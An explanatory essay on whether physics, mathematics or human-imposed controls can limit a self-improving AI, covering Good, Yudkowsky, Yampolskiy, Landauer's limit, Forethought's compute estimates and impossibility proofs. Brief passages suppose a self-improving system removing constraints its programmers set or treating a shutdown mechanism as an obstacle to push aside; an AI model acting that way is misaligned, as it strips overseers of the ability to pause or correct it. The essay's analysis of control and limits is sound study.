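# Limits on a self-improving AI: what physics sets and what people can impose

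## What a seed AI is, and two meanings of "limit"

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence built to improve its own design, starting from a modest first version. The first version builds a somewhat better second version, which builds a third, and because each version is also better at building, the gains compound. Computer scientists call this recursive self-improvement. Nobody has yet built a system that does it unaided. Roman Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed the idea in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* and left open the practical question of whether people could program a seed AI to improve until it reached a chosen level of intelligence, then pause and wait for further instructions.

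Stopping a self-improving AI at a chosen level is hard. It requires a way to measure the level, a way to make the system stop, and an instruction to stop that survives in a program that may by then have replaced most of its own code. Physics, mathematics or a shortage of chips might also halt the improvement before it reaches that level. So "limit" can mean one that nature sets or one that people set. The two interact, because people have more time to step in if nature slows the process down.

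### From Good's machine to the seed AI

The argument goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine. Good (1962) proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educating it, teaching it how it was built, and asking it for a larger and more economical design. The best-known version of the argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

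Good called such a machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yampolskiy quotes the sentence but leaves out this condition. The condition is odd because it relies on the machine to tell people how to control it. In 1959, Good had instead emphasized giving machines the aim of serving human beings.

Good's argument is weakest where he says the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Even if a machine can design a better one, that does not establish how much better it will be, or how much harder the next step will be. Yampolskiy reports that the philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing premise, which he called the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation. J. S. Hall made the related point that even if people can eventually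 build a machine that equals them, and that machine can then do the same, it does not logically follow that either can keep improving without bound.

The term "seed AI" came later. Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed to have invented it in a mailing-list message of November 1999, which described an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite its code and architecture. In his description, the AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses its new intelligence to do so again, until it reaches the limits of the available hardware or becomes clever enough to build new hardware quickly (he had nanotechnology in mind).

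*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gives the fuller account. It describes a seed AI as one designed to understand its own workings, alter them, and get better at doing both. Yudkowsky did not think an unintelligent program could make itself intelligent, though the word "seed" may suggest this. The method helps only once the system has some general intelligence to apply. Even then, he expected the early AI to work on small parts of itself, using simple performance measures that its programmers supplied.

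### Changing, improving, and improving at improving

A program can change itself without getting better, which Yampolskiy calls self-modification. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite their code with each copy so that antivirus software fails to recognise them, but they still do exactly what they did before.

Self-improvement means the program gets better at some task. A genetic algorithm, for instance, breeds many variants of a solution, keeps the fittest and breeds again. The solutions improve while the breeding procedure stays the same.

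Recursive self-improvement requires the improvement procedure to improve too. Yampolskiy's companion paper, *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, credits an early attempt to Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose 1987 diploma thesis applied genetic programming (the breeding of programs) to itself to evolve better ways of breeding programs. Yet the same paper describes recursive self-improvement as purely theoretical, with no working software known to exist. The two statements are compatible if "working" means that the gains keep coming, which has been hard to achieve.

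A compiler, the program that translates human-written code into machine instructions, shows why. An optimizing compiler also makes the result run faster, so a programmer can feed it its own code. Yampolskiy's illustrative figures are a gain of perhaps 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and after a few more passes nothing. The new compiler works faster but knows only the tricks that the old one knew. Yudkowsky's essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* compares this to buying a single bond. An investor who holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and spends the interest gets $5,000 a year and never owns more than $100,000. One who reinvests 80% of the interest has a holding that grows by 4% a year:

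y = $100,000 × 1.04^t

After 20 years that comes to about $219,000. Recursive self-improvement needs the second arrangement, in which the gains go back into whatever produces gains.

But reinvestment alone is not enough, because the returns may shrink too quickly. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes a pessimistic case in which an AI that invests w units of mental work in itself gets back only log(w). A million units of work return about 13.8 units, using natural logarithms, and reinvesting those 13.8 units raises the return by roughly 0.00001. He calls this outcome a "fizzle". If returns roughly sustain themselves, as they have in the world economy, the result is "combustion", and if they are much larger, it is an "explosion".

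The definition of recursive self-improvement is compatible with any of these outcomes, although people often write as if it implied one of them. LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement* entry, for example, says that each step will bring exponentially more improvement. Yudkowsky was more careful in 2002, writing that growth might be slower than exponential early on and faster later.

There is also disagreement about whether acquiring hardware counts as self-improvement. I. J. Good thought that a machine could improve itself beyond recognition "by acquiring new equipment". Yampolskiy excludes this, because a system that buys more memory gets better at its tasks but no better at improving itself. To qualify, it would have to engineer a faster kind of memory. This definition is clear, but it is a poor basis for imposing limits, because a system that only buys many chips may still become far more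 capable.

### Ceilings, bottlenecks and imposed limits

A ceiling is a level of performance that no system can exceed because of physics or mathematics. In checkers, for example, a program that already plays perfectly cannot play better, however intelligent it becomes. Yampolskiy uses this example in a longer argument against unlimited improvement.

A bottleneck is a scarce input, such as chips, energy or experiments, that slows improvement while the AI is still well below any ceiling. If an AI designs a better chip and then waits two years for a factory, the factory is the bottleneck. Unlike a ceiling, a bottleneck can be eased with money, time or a clever workaround.

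An imposed limit, such as Yampolskiy's pause, is a bound that people set on how far, how fast or in what way a system may improve itself.

Yudkowsky's 2013 account of the first nuclear pile shows how a natural limit and an imposed one can work together. On December 2, 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. Whether the reaction grew depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. The team slowly drew out a rod covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, until k reached 1.0006. The neutron level then doubled every two minutes, and the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes.

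The growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons come late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. If k had reached 1.0006 without counting these late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The fourteen doublings that took 28 minutes would have taken 1.4 seconds, too fast for anyone to respond by moving a rod by hand. The team could impose a limit because of this physical delay, and because Fermi understood the pile well enough to calculate in advance where the danger began.

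Yudkowsky offers the pile as an illustration, not as evidence about AI. He notes that a system that plans, unlike the uranium bricks, might treat the rod as an obstacle and try to push it back out.

People can limit a self-improving system in three places. The first is inside the system, in its goals or its code. Examples are Good's aim of serving human beings and a line of code that halts the system. Yampolskiy asks whether some parts, such as the goals or a module that verifies changes, would have to stay the same through every rewrite, much as some stretches of DNA have stayed the same across related species. He also thinks a system growing smarter and more rational would probably remove constraints that its programmers had put in.

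A limit can also be a check that every change must pass. An evaluator decides whether the successor, the next version of the system, is better than the present one and fit to replace it. The evaluator may be a test suite, a proof checker, a trained judge or a person. It may have to judge a system more intelligent than itself, and Yampolskiy lists testing intelligence above the tester's own level as an unsolved problem. Pausing the system at a chosen level has the same problem if that level is above the tester's.

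The remaining place to impose a limit is the supply of physical inputs, such as chips, electricity and a network connection. People can switch off the power without understanding the code. But this limit holds only while the system needs something it cannot get elsewhere, and Yudkowsky's 1999 seed AI was meant to eventually be able to build its own hardware.

### Counting computation

The usual unit in arguments about the supply of chips is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation, such as one multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. The totals are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, which are factors of ten.

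Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each of which performs 10^15 FLOP per second. Together they perform 10^19 FLOP per second, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes ten million seconds, or about 116 days. The company's researchers then find a training method that reaches the same result with a tenth of the computation. In 116 days the chips still perform 10^26 FLOP, but they achieve what would have taken 10^27 FLOP by the old method. Effective compute (computation multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it) has risen by one order of magnitude without any physical change. If the company then buys ten times as many chips, effective compute rises by another order of magnitude.

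Recursive self-improvement can work on either factor. New chips need factories, while a better training method may need only thought and some experiments. A rule that caps FLOP therefore limits the hardware but does not limit improvements to the method.

### When the thing that improves is a company

Yudkowsky's 1999 message describes one program that reads and rewrites its own source code. Today, the system that improves is an AI company, made up of several thousand people, the models they have already trained, and the data centres both depend on. People decide what to try, the models write much of the code and run experiments, and together they produce the next model. Anthropic says its Claude models wrote 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, but Der Spiegel (2026) reports that Anthropic believed truly recursive systems had not yet been achieved, though they "could arrive before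 most institutions are prepared".

In 2015 Yampolskiy was reluctant to count this as self-improvement. Scientists were already using better software to build better AI, but the scientists themselves stayed the same, and he classed such combinations of people and machines as "indirect" recursive improvement.

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his personal views, proposed a different division in November 2026. He calls recursion weak when a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself, as when Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron. He calls it strong when the technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own. Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion at the AI companies and almost none of strong recursion, which as far as anyone knows has never happened with any technology. He wants laws that keep people in practical control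 of AI development, but he opposes a ban on using AI to build better AI. Such a ban would apply to his employer, so he has an interest in how the distinction is drawn, though it may still be sound.

Yudkowsky had used almost the same words in 2002, with a different test. He called a process weakly self-improving if an unchanging improver works on a growing stock of material. His example is human culture, because knowledge accumulated at an accelerating rate while the brain stayed much the same. The process is strongly self-improving if the gains also make the improver more intelligent. Suppose people at a company choose the research questions and models do the experiments, with each generation of models doing them better. Ball would call this weak, since people still do the planning. By Yudkowsky's test it is already partly strong, because the improver consists of people and models together,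 and the models are getting smarter.

Ball's test seems more useful for deciding who is in charge. It is little help in judging speed, and Ball accepts that weak recursion could raise capabilities over the coming year or so faster than anything seen so far. A company could stay within his limit and still move too fast for the people who are meant to check its work.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is. An improvement loop needs a way to tell what counts as better, and in coding and mathematics a computer can often provide one by checking the answer. Salvaggio doubts that success there carries over to other parts of research, such as noticing that an approach has failed and starting again. He argues that a system fed only its own output ends like a microphone held up to its own loudspeaker. This argument applies more to the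 lone program of 1999 than to a company, which constantly takes in new people, new data and customer complaints. But in that case the company is what improves itself, and a model that depends on those inputs is not improving itself in the sense Yudkowsky first meant.

Where the boundary goes also determines what would have to pause. A single program can be halted by stopping one process on a known set of machines. Halting a company's improvement means stopping its training runs and experiments, and deciding whether staff may keep using last year's model, which may itself be a good researcher. But a company has managers, an electricity bill and a street address, and a court can order it to stop.

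## Physical calculations: how far computation can go

A seed AI, whether it is one program or a whole company, runs on physical machines, and the laws of physics limit what those machines can do. Physicists have calculated several of these limits since the early 1960s. Landauer's limit concerns the heat a computer must give off, and others concern its speed, its memory and the time a signal takes to cross it. The physics behind most of them is well established. It is much less clear how far today's AI is below these limits, because nobody knows how much intelligence a given amount of computation can produce.

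### The heat cost of erasing a bit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that a computer must give off some heat whenever it erases information. The argument uses entropy, which measures how many arrangements a physical system might be in. If there are W equally likely arrangements, the entropy is

S = k ln W

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. A bit that may hold either 0 or 1 has two possible arrangements, so its entropy is k ln 2. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0 whatever it held before. That leaves one arrangement, and the bit's entropy drops to zero. But under the second law of thermodynamics total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. If the surroundings are at temperature T, they must absorb heat of at least

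E = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits. A colder computer could use less energy per bit, but on Earth it would need a refrigerator, which would use at least as much energy as the computer saved.

The research organisation Forethought converts this limit into FLOP per joule in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). If a chip works with 8-bit numbers, each FLOP takes in two of them and puts out one, so at least 8 bits are erased. Forethought adds a little for intermediate steps and rounds the total to 10 erasures per FLOP. One joule is then enough for about 3 × 10^19 FLOP. Forethought assumes current chips perform about 10^13 FLOP per joule, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

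The weakest step is the estimate of 10 erasures, which Forethought calls a rough ballpark. A real circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers contains hundreds of logic gates, and most of them discard information. If the best possible design needed 100 erasures, the gap would shrink to 5.5 orders of magnitude.

Even so, the gap is very large. A training run of 10^29 FLOP at 10^13 FLOP per joule uses 10^16 joules, the output of a large power station (1.2 gigawatts) over 100 days. At Forethought's ceiling, the same run would use about 930 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an American household uses in a month.

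### Computing without erasing

A logical operation must dissipate kT ln 2 of energy as heat only if it loses information, as the physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). The mathematician John von Neumann had wrongly speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must do so. The operation NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so you can work out the input from the output, and in principle NOT need not give off any heat. The operation AND returns 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, so AND loses information and must give off heat.

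A computer can avoid the loss by keeping its inputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes in three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Because the gate keeps those two, it can run backwards. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible steps like this are enough for any computation. The leftover inputs pile up in memory, but the machine can copy out its answer and then run the calculation in reverse, which returns the memory to its blank starting state without erasing anything.

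A reversible computer could therefore dissipate less than kT ln 2 of energy per operation. Lloyd describes the gate as taking energy from a store, such as a battery, and returning it afterwards. He reports that engineers have built reversible circuits that waste considerably less energy than ordinary ones. Landauer (1996) argued in *Minimal Energy Requirements in Communication* that transmitting a bit has no unavoidable minimum energy requirement either, although he offered his schemes as an analysis of ultimate limits, not as practical procedures.

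Errors are harder to avoid, and a computer has to erase the wrong bit to correct one. Lloyd concludes that computation need not give off heat in principle, but that any actual computer will. The reversible circuits built so far also save energy by switching slowly, so a reversible machine would need more hardware to do the same work in the same time. Still, the limit of 6.5 orders of magnitude applies only to chips that erase bits as they go. Forethought accepts that reversible computing could go further but does not estimate how far.

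### Bounds on speed and memory

Landauer's limit does not restrict how fast a computer can run if it has plenty of energy and cooling. In *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962), Hans Bremermann conjectured that no system, artificial or living, can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass, where processing a bit means sending it through a channel inside the machine. By Einstein's equation, a machine of mass m has at most mc² of energy with which to represent information. Bremermann then used Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to limit how finely the machine can distinguish energy levels in a given time, which gives a maximum of mc²/h bits per second, where h is Planck's constant.

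Using this bound, Bremermann calculated that a computer with the mass of the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, could have processed about 10^93 bits. Chess has about 10^120 possible sequences of moves, so even this computer could not have listed them all. He concluded that faster machines alone would not solve the problems then holding up pattern recognition and theorem proving. A seed AI would likewise need better methods as well as more hardware.

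Critics faulted Bremermann's derivation, and Lloyd repeats their charge that he misinterpreted the uncertainty principle. In *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information*, the physicists Jacob Bekenstein and Marcelo Schiffer judged Bremermann's result partly vindicated because sounder arguments lead to a bound of the same form.

Lloyd's speed limit rests on a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to move from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it (ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π). Each logical operation involves such a move, so the system can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Lloyd applies this to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass is available as energy, E is about 9 × 10^16 joules and the limit is 5.4258 ×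 10^50 operations per second. This is less than three times Bremermann's figure for a kilogram, although the two men count slightly different things. Dividing the energy among more processors does not raise the total, because each one then runs proportionally more slowly.

Bekenstein's bound limits how much information fits into a given space with a given energy. He published it in 1981 in *Universal upper bound on the entropy-to-energy ratio for bounded systems*, using a thought experiment about black holes. A black hole that swallows an object gains entropy in proportion to its own growth. If a small, light object could hold unlimited entropy, dropping it into a black hole would reduce the total entropy of the universe, which the second law forbids. For a system of radius R and energy E, the bound in bits is

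I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

The Wikipedia article *Bekenstein bound* applies the bound to a 1.5-kilogram human brain and gets an upper limit of about 2.6 × 10^42 bits, enough to describe the brain down to its quantum state.

No known device comes close to that. Lloyd separately estimated his laptop's memory at 2.13 × 10^31 bits by treating its energy as radiation that fills its one-litre volume. Bekenstein's formula would allow tens of billions of times more for the same kilogram. *Optimizing entropy bounds for macroscopic systems* (Bekenstein, 2014) derives a limit for ordinary systems that is usually much tighter than his universal one.

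The ultimate laptop is also impossible to build. To use all its energy, it would have to turn its matter into radiation at nearly 600 million kelvin, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even with fewer than one error per 10 billion operations, it would have to shed heat at 4 × 10^26 watts, about the Sun's total power output. Lloyd's more modest design stores one bit on each atomic nucleus in a kilogram of ordinary matter and reaches about 10^40 operations per second. A present-day AI chip performs around 10^15 FLOP per second, which is more than twenty orders of magnitude slower even after counting the many logical operations in each FLOP.

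### The delay across a large machine

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres per second. A signal therefore takes at least 3.3 microseconds to cross a data centre one kilometre wide. In that time, a processor running at two billion cycles per second completes more than 6,000 cycles. In Lloyd's laptop, which is ten centimetres wide, a bit could flip about 10 billion times before a signal crossed it.

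The delay matters most when each step needs the result of the step before. If a task splits into independent pieces, a large machine can work on all of them at once. Training a large AI model is somewhere in between, because the chips work in parallel but must keep exchanging results. Dan Roberts points out in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion* that the typical distance between chips grows with the square root of the floor area, so better cables cannot remove the delay. A machine spread around the Earth's orbit to collect sunlight would need about 17 minutes to send a message across, so it would work more like many separate computers than like one.

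Memory has a similar problem. Lloyd considers a machine that stores 10^23 bits on individual atoms and reads them one after another at 10^12 bits per second. Reading the whole memory once would take more than 3,000 years (Lloyd says about 10,000), so the machine would have to read many parts at once.

Recursive self-improvement is partly sequential, since each version has to exist before it can build the next. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so each generation has a minimum time. But signal delays inside a data centre last microseconds, while a training run takes weeks or months, so this minimum is far below the time a generation takes now.

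### How much room is left

Lloyd's figures describe machines that nobody knows how to build. Forethought's estimates are closer to present technology. They cover how much effective compute could grow before progress runs into what Forethought calls effective physical limits, through three feedback loops in which AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or (with robots) build more chips. The estimates leave out regulation and other human constraints.

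| Source of growth | Room in orders of magnitude | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 12 (range 9 to 15) | Comparison with human learning, plus a guess at how far software could surpass the brain |
| Chip technology | About 2 with present technology, about 6 in total | A 200-fold gain estimated by the research group Epoch, then Landauer's limit |
| Chip production on Earth | About 5 | 100 times AI's present share of electricity, and 3,000 times present energy capture |
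| Chip production with all the Sun's energy | About 9 more | Solar collectors in space |

Better software alone gives about 12 orders of magnitude, and better chip designs raise the total to 18. Building more chips raises it to 23 on Earth, or 32 with all the Sun's energy. The orders of magnitude add because the underlying factors multiply. Forethought thinks the true limits might be higher.

The "effective physical limit" on production is very high. AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity when Forethought made the estimate, so a hundredfold increase would raise their share to between 10% and 30%. The further 3,000-fold increase would require covering much of the planet with solar panels, which is physically possible, but the people who live there might not allow it.

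### Where the software figure comes from

The software estimate is the largest entry in the table and the least certain. It starts from the computation in a human lifetime of learning, which Forethought puts at 10^24 FLOP. A brain that performed the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second would reach that total in about 30 years. But brains do not perform floating-point operations, and estimates of how many would match their activity differ by several orders of magnitude.

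Forethought then used GPT-6, which was still hypothetical in March 2025, to represent an AI of roughly human ability. It assumed that training computation would grow by the same factor from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which gives a training run of 10^29 FLOP. If each of those FLOP were as useful as one in a brain, the model would need 100,000 times as much computation as a person to learn as much. This is the source of the first 5 orders of magnitude. Forethought says that a FLOP in the model could be more or less useful than one in a brain.

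The remaining 4 to 10 orders of magnitude are an estimate of how much better a learner could be than a brain. People spend little of their lives on focused study, and they could learn from much better material. The brain is also "severely undertrained", meaning it takes in little data for its number of connections. Evolution, which searches blindly, produced the brain's methods of learning, and those methods had to suit a biological body. People also have to coordinate through language, which is slow.

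These reasons are all plausible, but none is backed by a measurement. One objection is that much human learning happens in the first few years of life, and evolution has had a long time to tune that learning, so better schooling might save little. The objection is weaker for later learning, such as mathematics or programming, because evolution has had almost no time to adapt to those subjects.

The range of 4 to 10 comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, which uses it to model how fast AI software could improve. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic complained that the model was more complex and seemed more rigorous than its evidence justified, and gave this range as an example. The criticism seems fair, because running a model thousands of times with different inputs shows how the result depends on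 those inputs but doesn't make a guessed input more accurate.

Forethought calls its work a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. An earlier version gave the software figure as 13 orders of magnitude instead of 12.

### How long the room would last

Twelve orders of magnitude sound like an enormous distance, but steady exponential growth covers them fairly quickly. A factor of 10^12 is about 40 doublings. Suppose that software efficiency triples every year, which is close to some measurements of past progress. The time needed to reach the ceiling is then

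12 / log10(3) ≈ 25 years

If AI systems took over the research and improved efficiency ten times as fast, efficiency would triple about every five weeks and reach the ceiling in two and a half years. If the ceiling were 13 orders of magnitude away (about 43 doublings), reaching it would take 27 years without the speedup and a little under three with it.

Estimates of the ceiling range from 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, a millionfold difference, but this changes the time needed to reach it only from 19 years to 31 at the slower pace and from about 1.9 years to 3.1 at the faster one. The pace of research affects the date much more than the height of the ceiling does. The calculation assumes a constant pace, but progress would probably slow as the easier improvements ran out.

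### What would bind first

These ceilings do show that improvement cannot go on forever. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh used the existence of fundamental limits as one argument against runaway growth in machine intelligence. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that the limits certainly exist but may be too far away to affect an intelligence explosion in practice. (He also suggested that the constants of physics might change over time, which does little for his case.)

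The numbers support Yampolskiy's main point. At Forethought's version of Landauer's limit, a human lifetime of learning at 10^24 FLOP would take about 33,000 joules, less than a full phone battery holds. A system could become far more capable than any person and still be nowhere near that limit. Physical limits therefore cannot serve as a safeguard, because the dangerous period would be over before a system reached them.

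Roberts, a physicist writing for the venture capital firm Sequoia, argues that unlimited computation is impossible because about 10^37 AI chips gathered in one place would eventually collapse into a black hole under their own gravity. He says of recursive self-improvement, "This cycle will stop." But 10^37 chips would weigh something like a hundred million Suns. Roberts himself thinks physical limits probably make no practical difference to people who see AI as a new technology, even an extremely transformative one, and matter only to those who imagine it as an infinitely powerful god.

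Heat, electricity, money and construction time are much nearer obstacles. Roberts cites estimates that silicon transistors can shrink by only another factor of four before heat causes errors. He also calculates that eight million of the chips then in use would need as much power as New York City at its summer peak, excluding cooling. A company can buy chips faster than it can build a power station or get permission to connect one to the grid.

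The Effective Altruism Forum post *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* cites a calculation of this kind by the philosopher Toby Ord. Companies have already scaled up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. According to Ord, scaling it up by as much again would take a million data centres and five times the electricity the world generates in a year. The post calls this physically impossible. It is impossible with existing power stations, but Forethought's limits for energy on Earth are far higher. Ord describes a bottleneck that better training methods or new power stations could relieve.

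Such bottlenecks are more useful than ceilings to people who want to impose a limit. A power station takes years to build and is hard to hide, so a government has time to notice it and decide what to do. But if chips became a million times more efficient, the same cap on electricity would allow a million times as much computation. The cap would also do little to slow improvements in software, the largest entry in Forethought's table.

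## Proofs about how far a program can improve itself

Caps on chips and electricity do little to slow improvements in software, so it matters whether mathematics limits software too. Learning programs have tended to improve for a while and then stall, and Yampolskiy reports that critics call the hope of doing better the "bootstrap fallacy". These failures suggest a limit, but only a proof could show that every program must fail. Several researchers have offered such proofs. Most of their mathematics is sound, but it usually limits something other than a program's skill or speed.

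### If it can build a better solver, was it one already?

Yampolskiy gives the simplest argument in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem, but it rewrites its own code and the new version can. The original program did the rewriting, so the rewriting counts as part of how that program solves the problem. The original program could therefore solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. Yampolskiy concludes that no program can make itself able to solve a problem it could not solve before.

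This works only if "can solve" means "would solve eventually, given unlimited time and memory". People who expect an intelligence explosion care about what a system can do in a limited time. Suppose a program factors a 40-digit number by testing every possible divisor. If the number is the product of two 20-digit primes, the program may have to test almost 10^20 divisors, which takes about 3,000 years at a billion per second. Now suppose the program instead spends a week writing a better factoring program that uses a known faster method and finishes within a minute. By Yampolskiy's definition, nothing has improved, because the old program would eventually have found the same factors.

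The same reasoning would show that a programmer cannot write a chess program that beats her. She could follow the program's instructions with pencil and paper, so in principle she could already play that well, although a single move might take her thousands of years. Similarly, a machine may be able to build only machines it could simulate, but the one it builds can run much faster than the simulation. The forum post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* answers a related argument in this way.

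Yampolskiy's proof also assumes that the program produced the change without outside help. If the program found the better method in a textbook, part of the solution came from the textbook, and the proof no longer reaches a contradiction.

### What the nth version can know

Matt Mahoney, a programmer known for his work on data compression, made the assumption of isolation explicit in *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008). He asked for a model of self-improvement in which agents "have to figure it out for themselves". He excluded agents that receive outside information on how to improve, as well as genetic algorithms, because they rely on an outside test to pick the winners.

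Mahoney later proved a bound on such systems, as Yampolskiy reports. The bound uses algorithmic (or Kolmogorov) complexity, which *Complexity and Intelligence* defines as the size of the shortest program that produces a given pattern. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program prints them, while a million coin tosses almost always have high complexity because no program much shorter than the full list can reproduce them.

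In Mahoney's model, a goal is a function that scores a program's output, and each version must do better by that score than the last. The first version, P₁, outputs P₂ when someone asks it for a successor, P₂ outputs P₃, and so on. To specify the nth version, you need only P₁, the number n, and a short instruction to ask for a successor n − 1 times. If K stands for algorithmic complexity, then

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + smaller terms

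because it takes about log₂ n bits to write down n. The millionth version can be only about 20 bits more complex than the first, and the billionth about 30, plus a small overhead.

The proof is correct. Yampolskiy takes it to imply that very little gain in knowledge is possible in practice, which is true of facts that do not follow from anything in the first version of the program. For example, a ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits. A program that receives no outside information can print all ten billion possible numbers, but it cannot work out which one is yours.

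A program can become more skilled without gaining information, as chess shows. The rules fit on a page and determine the perfect move in every position. A short program, with low algorithmic complexity, could in principle find that move by following every line of play to its end. But it would never finish, since even Bremermann's computer with the mass of the Earth could not list every sequence of moves. A program that plays nearly as well in a few seconds is far more useful, yet it need not contain any information that the rules lack.

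AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself, and it became stronger than any person. Its trained network holds millions of numbers, but in principle the training program and the starting value of its random-number generator are enough to reproduce them all. So AlphaZero's entire improvement is within Mahoney's bound.

Yampolskiy mentions this bound together with the logarithmic returns in Yudkowsky's "fizzle", but Yudkowsky's logarithm describes how much the AI gains from its work, while Mahoney's describes only how long a description of the nth version must be. A system that doubled its speed with each version could still satisfy Mahoney's bound.

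### Problems that stay hard

No program can solve certain problems. The best known is the halting problem, which requires deciding, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Many other problems can be solved, but computer scientists believe that no method can solve them quickly in every case, such as finding the shortest route through n cities. If a problem takes 2^n steps, a computer that is a thousand times faster can increase n by only about 10 in the same time. Yampolskiy infers that people and machines will only ever solve such problems approximately, and that any improvement will come from more hardware rather than more intelligence.

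The conclusion about intelligence does not follow, because these results concern exact answers in the worst case. Programs have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of points, because practical cases have structure that a good method can exploit. A route 1% longer than the shortest is also good enough for most purposes, and a cleverer method finds one with less computation. Yampolskiy himself warns that the usual notation for how running time grows hides constant factors, which can decide which program is faster in practice.

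He also cites the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann, who places human intelligence at a certain level in an infinite hierarchy of problems and doubts that machines will get much higher. But Wiedermann expects future machines to solve the same problems as people, but much faster and more reliably. AI research is one of those problems, so this would be enough for a seed AI.

The No Free Lunch theorems seem to rule out more. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose each of three closed boxes either holds a prize or is empty, with all eight arrangements equally likely. If you open the first box and find a prize, four arrangements remain possible, and the second box holds a prize in two of them. The same is true if the first box is empty. Opening one box therefore gives you no information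 about the others, so no order of opening them is better than another. Yampolskiy concludes that a program cannot search the space of possible minds, because it has no information to narrow the search.

But the theorems average over all problems, and nearly all of those are noise. With 30 boxes there are about a billion arrangements, and fewer than one in a thousand have a description shorter than 20 bits. Real tasks are much more regular. A small change to a working program often leaves a program that behaves similarly, and a training method that suits a small model often suits a larger one. A seed AI would also start with designs that already work, which narrows the search greatly. The theorems do rule out a learner that succeeds without any assumptions about the world, so an AI whose assumptions suit programming may do badly on other tasks.

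### Rewriting the code and connecting it to something new

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Chien-Ping Lu, 2026) gives a more careful version of the claim that a program cannot rewrite itself into something fundamentally more capable. Lu supposes that a system can consult some resource, such as a database or a teacher, and defines a layer as all the yes-or-no questions that some program with this resource could answer correctly in every case, given unlimited time. A system that uses only this resource stays in the same layer however often it rewrites itself, even if it rewrites the part that does the improving.

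The proof relies on one fixed program simulating the whole changing system. This program stores the current code as data, carries out each rewrite, and runs the result, so it gives every answer the changing system gives. A participant named Denis had made the point informally in a 2008 mailing-list exchange about a small self-improving program Mahoney had written. He saw no substantial difference between program and data, and called self-rewriting "only an illusion".

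Lu's theorem holds, and it implies that a system cannot gain the power to solve the halting problem for programs like itself by rewriting its code. But Good's intelligence explosion needs only better and better machine design, and people already design machines without solving the halting problem. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, therefore overstates a result of this kind when it describes it as ruling out the "qualitative capability jump" that stories about self-improvement assume. Lu accepts that the theorem puts no ceiling on practical improvement. One of Lu's examples is a program that slowly works out answers and stores them in a table, so the range of questions it can answer quickly grows forever even though the program never leaves its layer.

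Lu's results about outside resources matter more in practice. A program that passes questions on to a new database can answer everything the database can, without any change to its own code. Some answers have to come from outside. Suppose a person secretly picks 0 or 1, and nothing the system can observe depends on the choice. No rule can guarantee the right answer, however intelligent the system is, because the rule would have to give different answers in two situations that look identical to the system. A single truthful message revealing the choice, or a leak through some other channel, would solve the problem.

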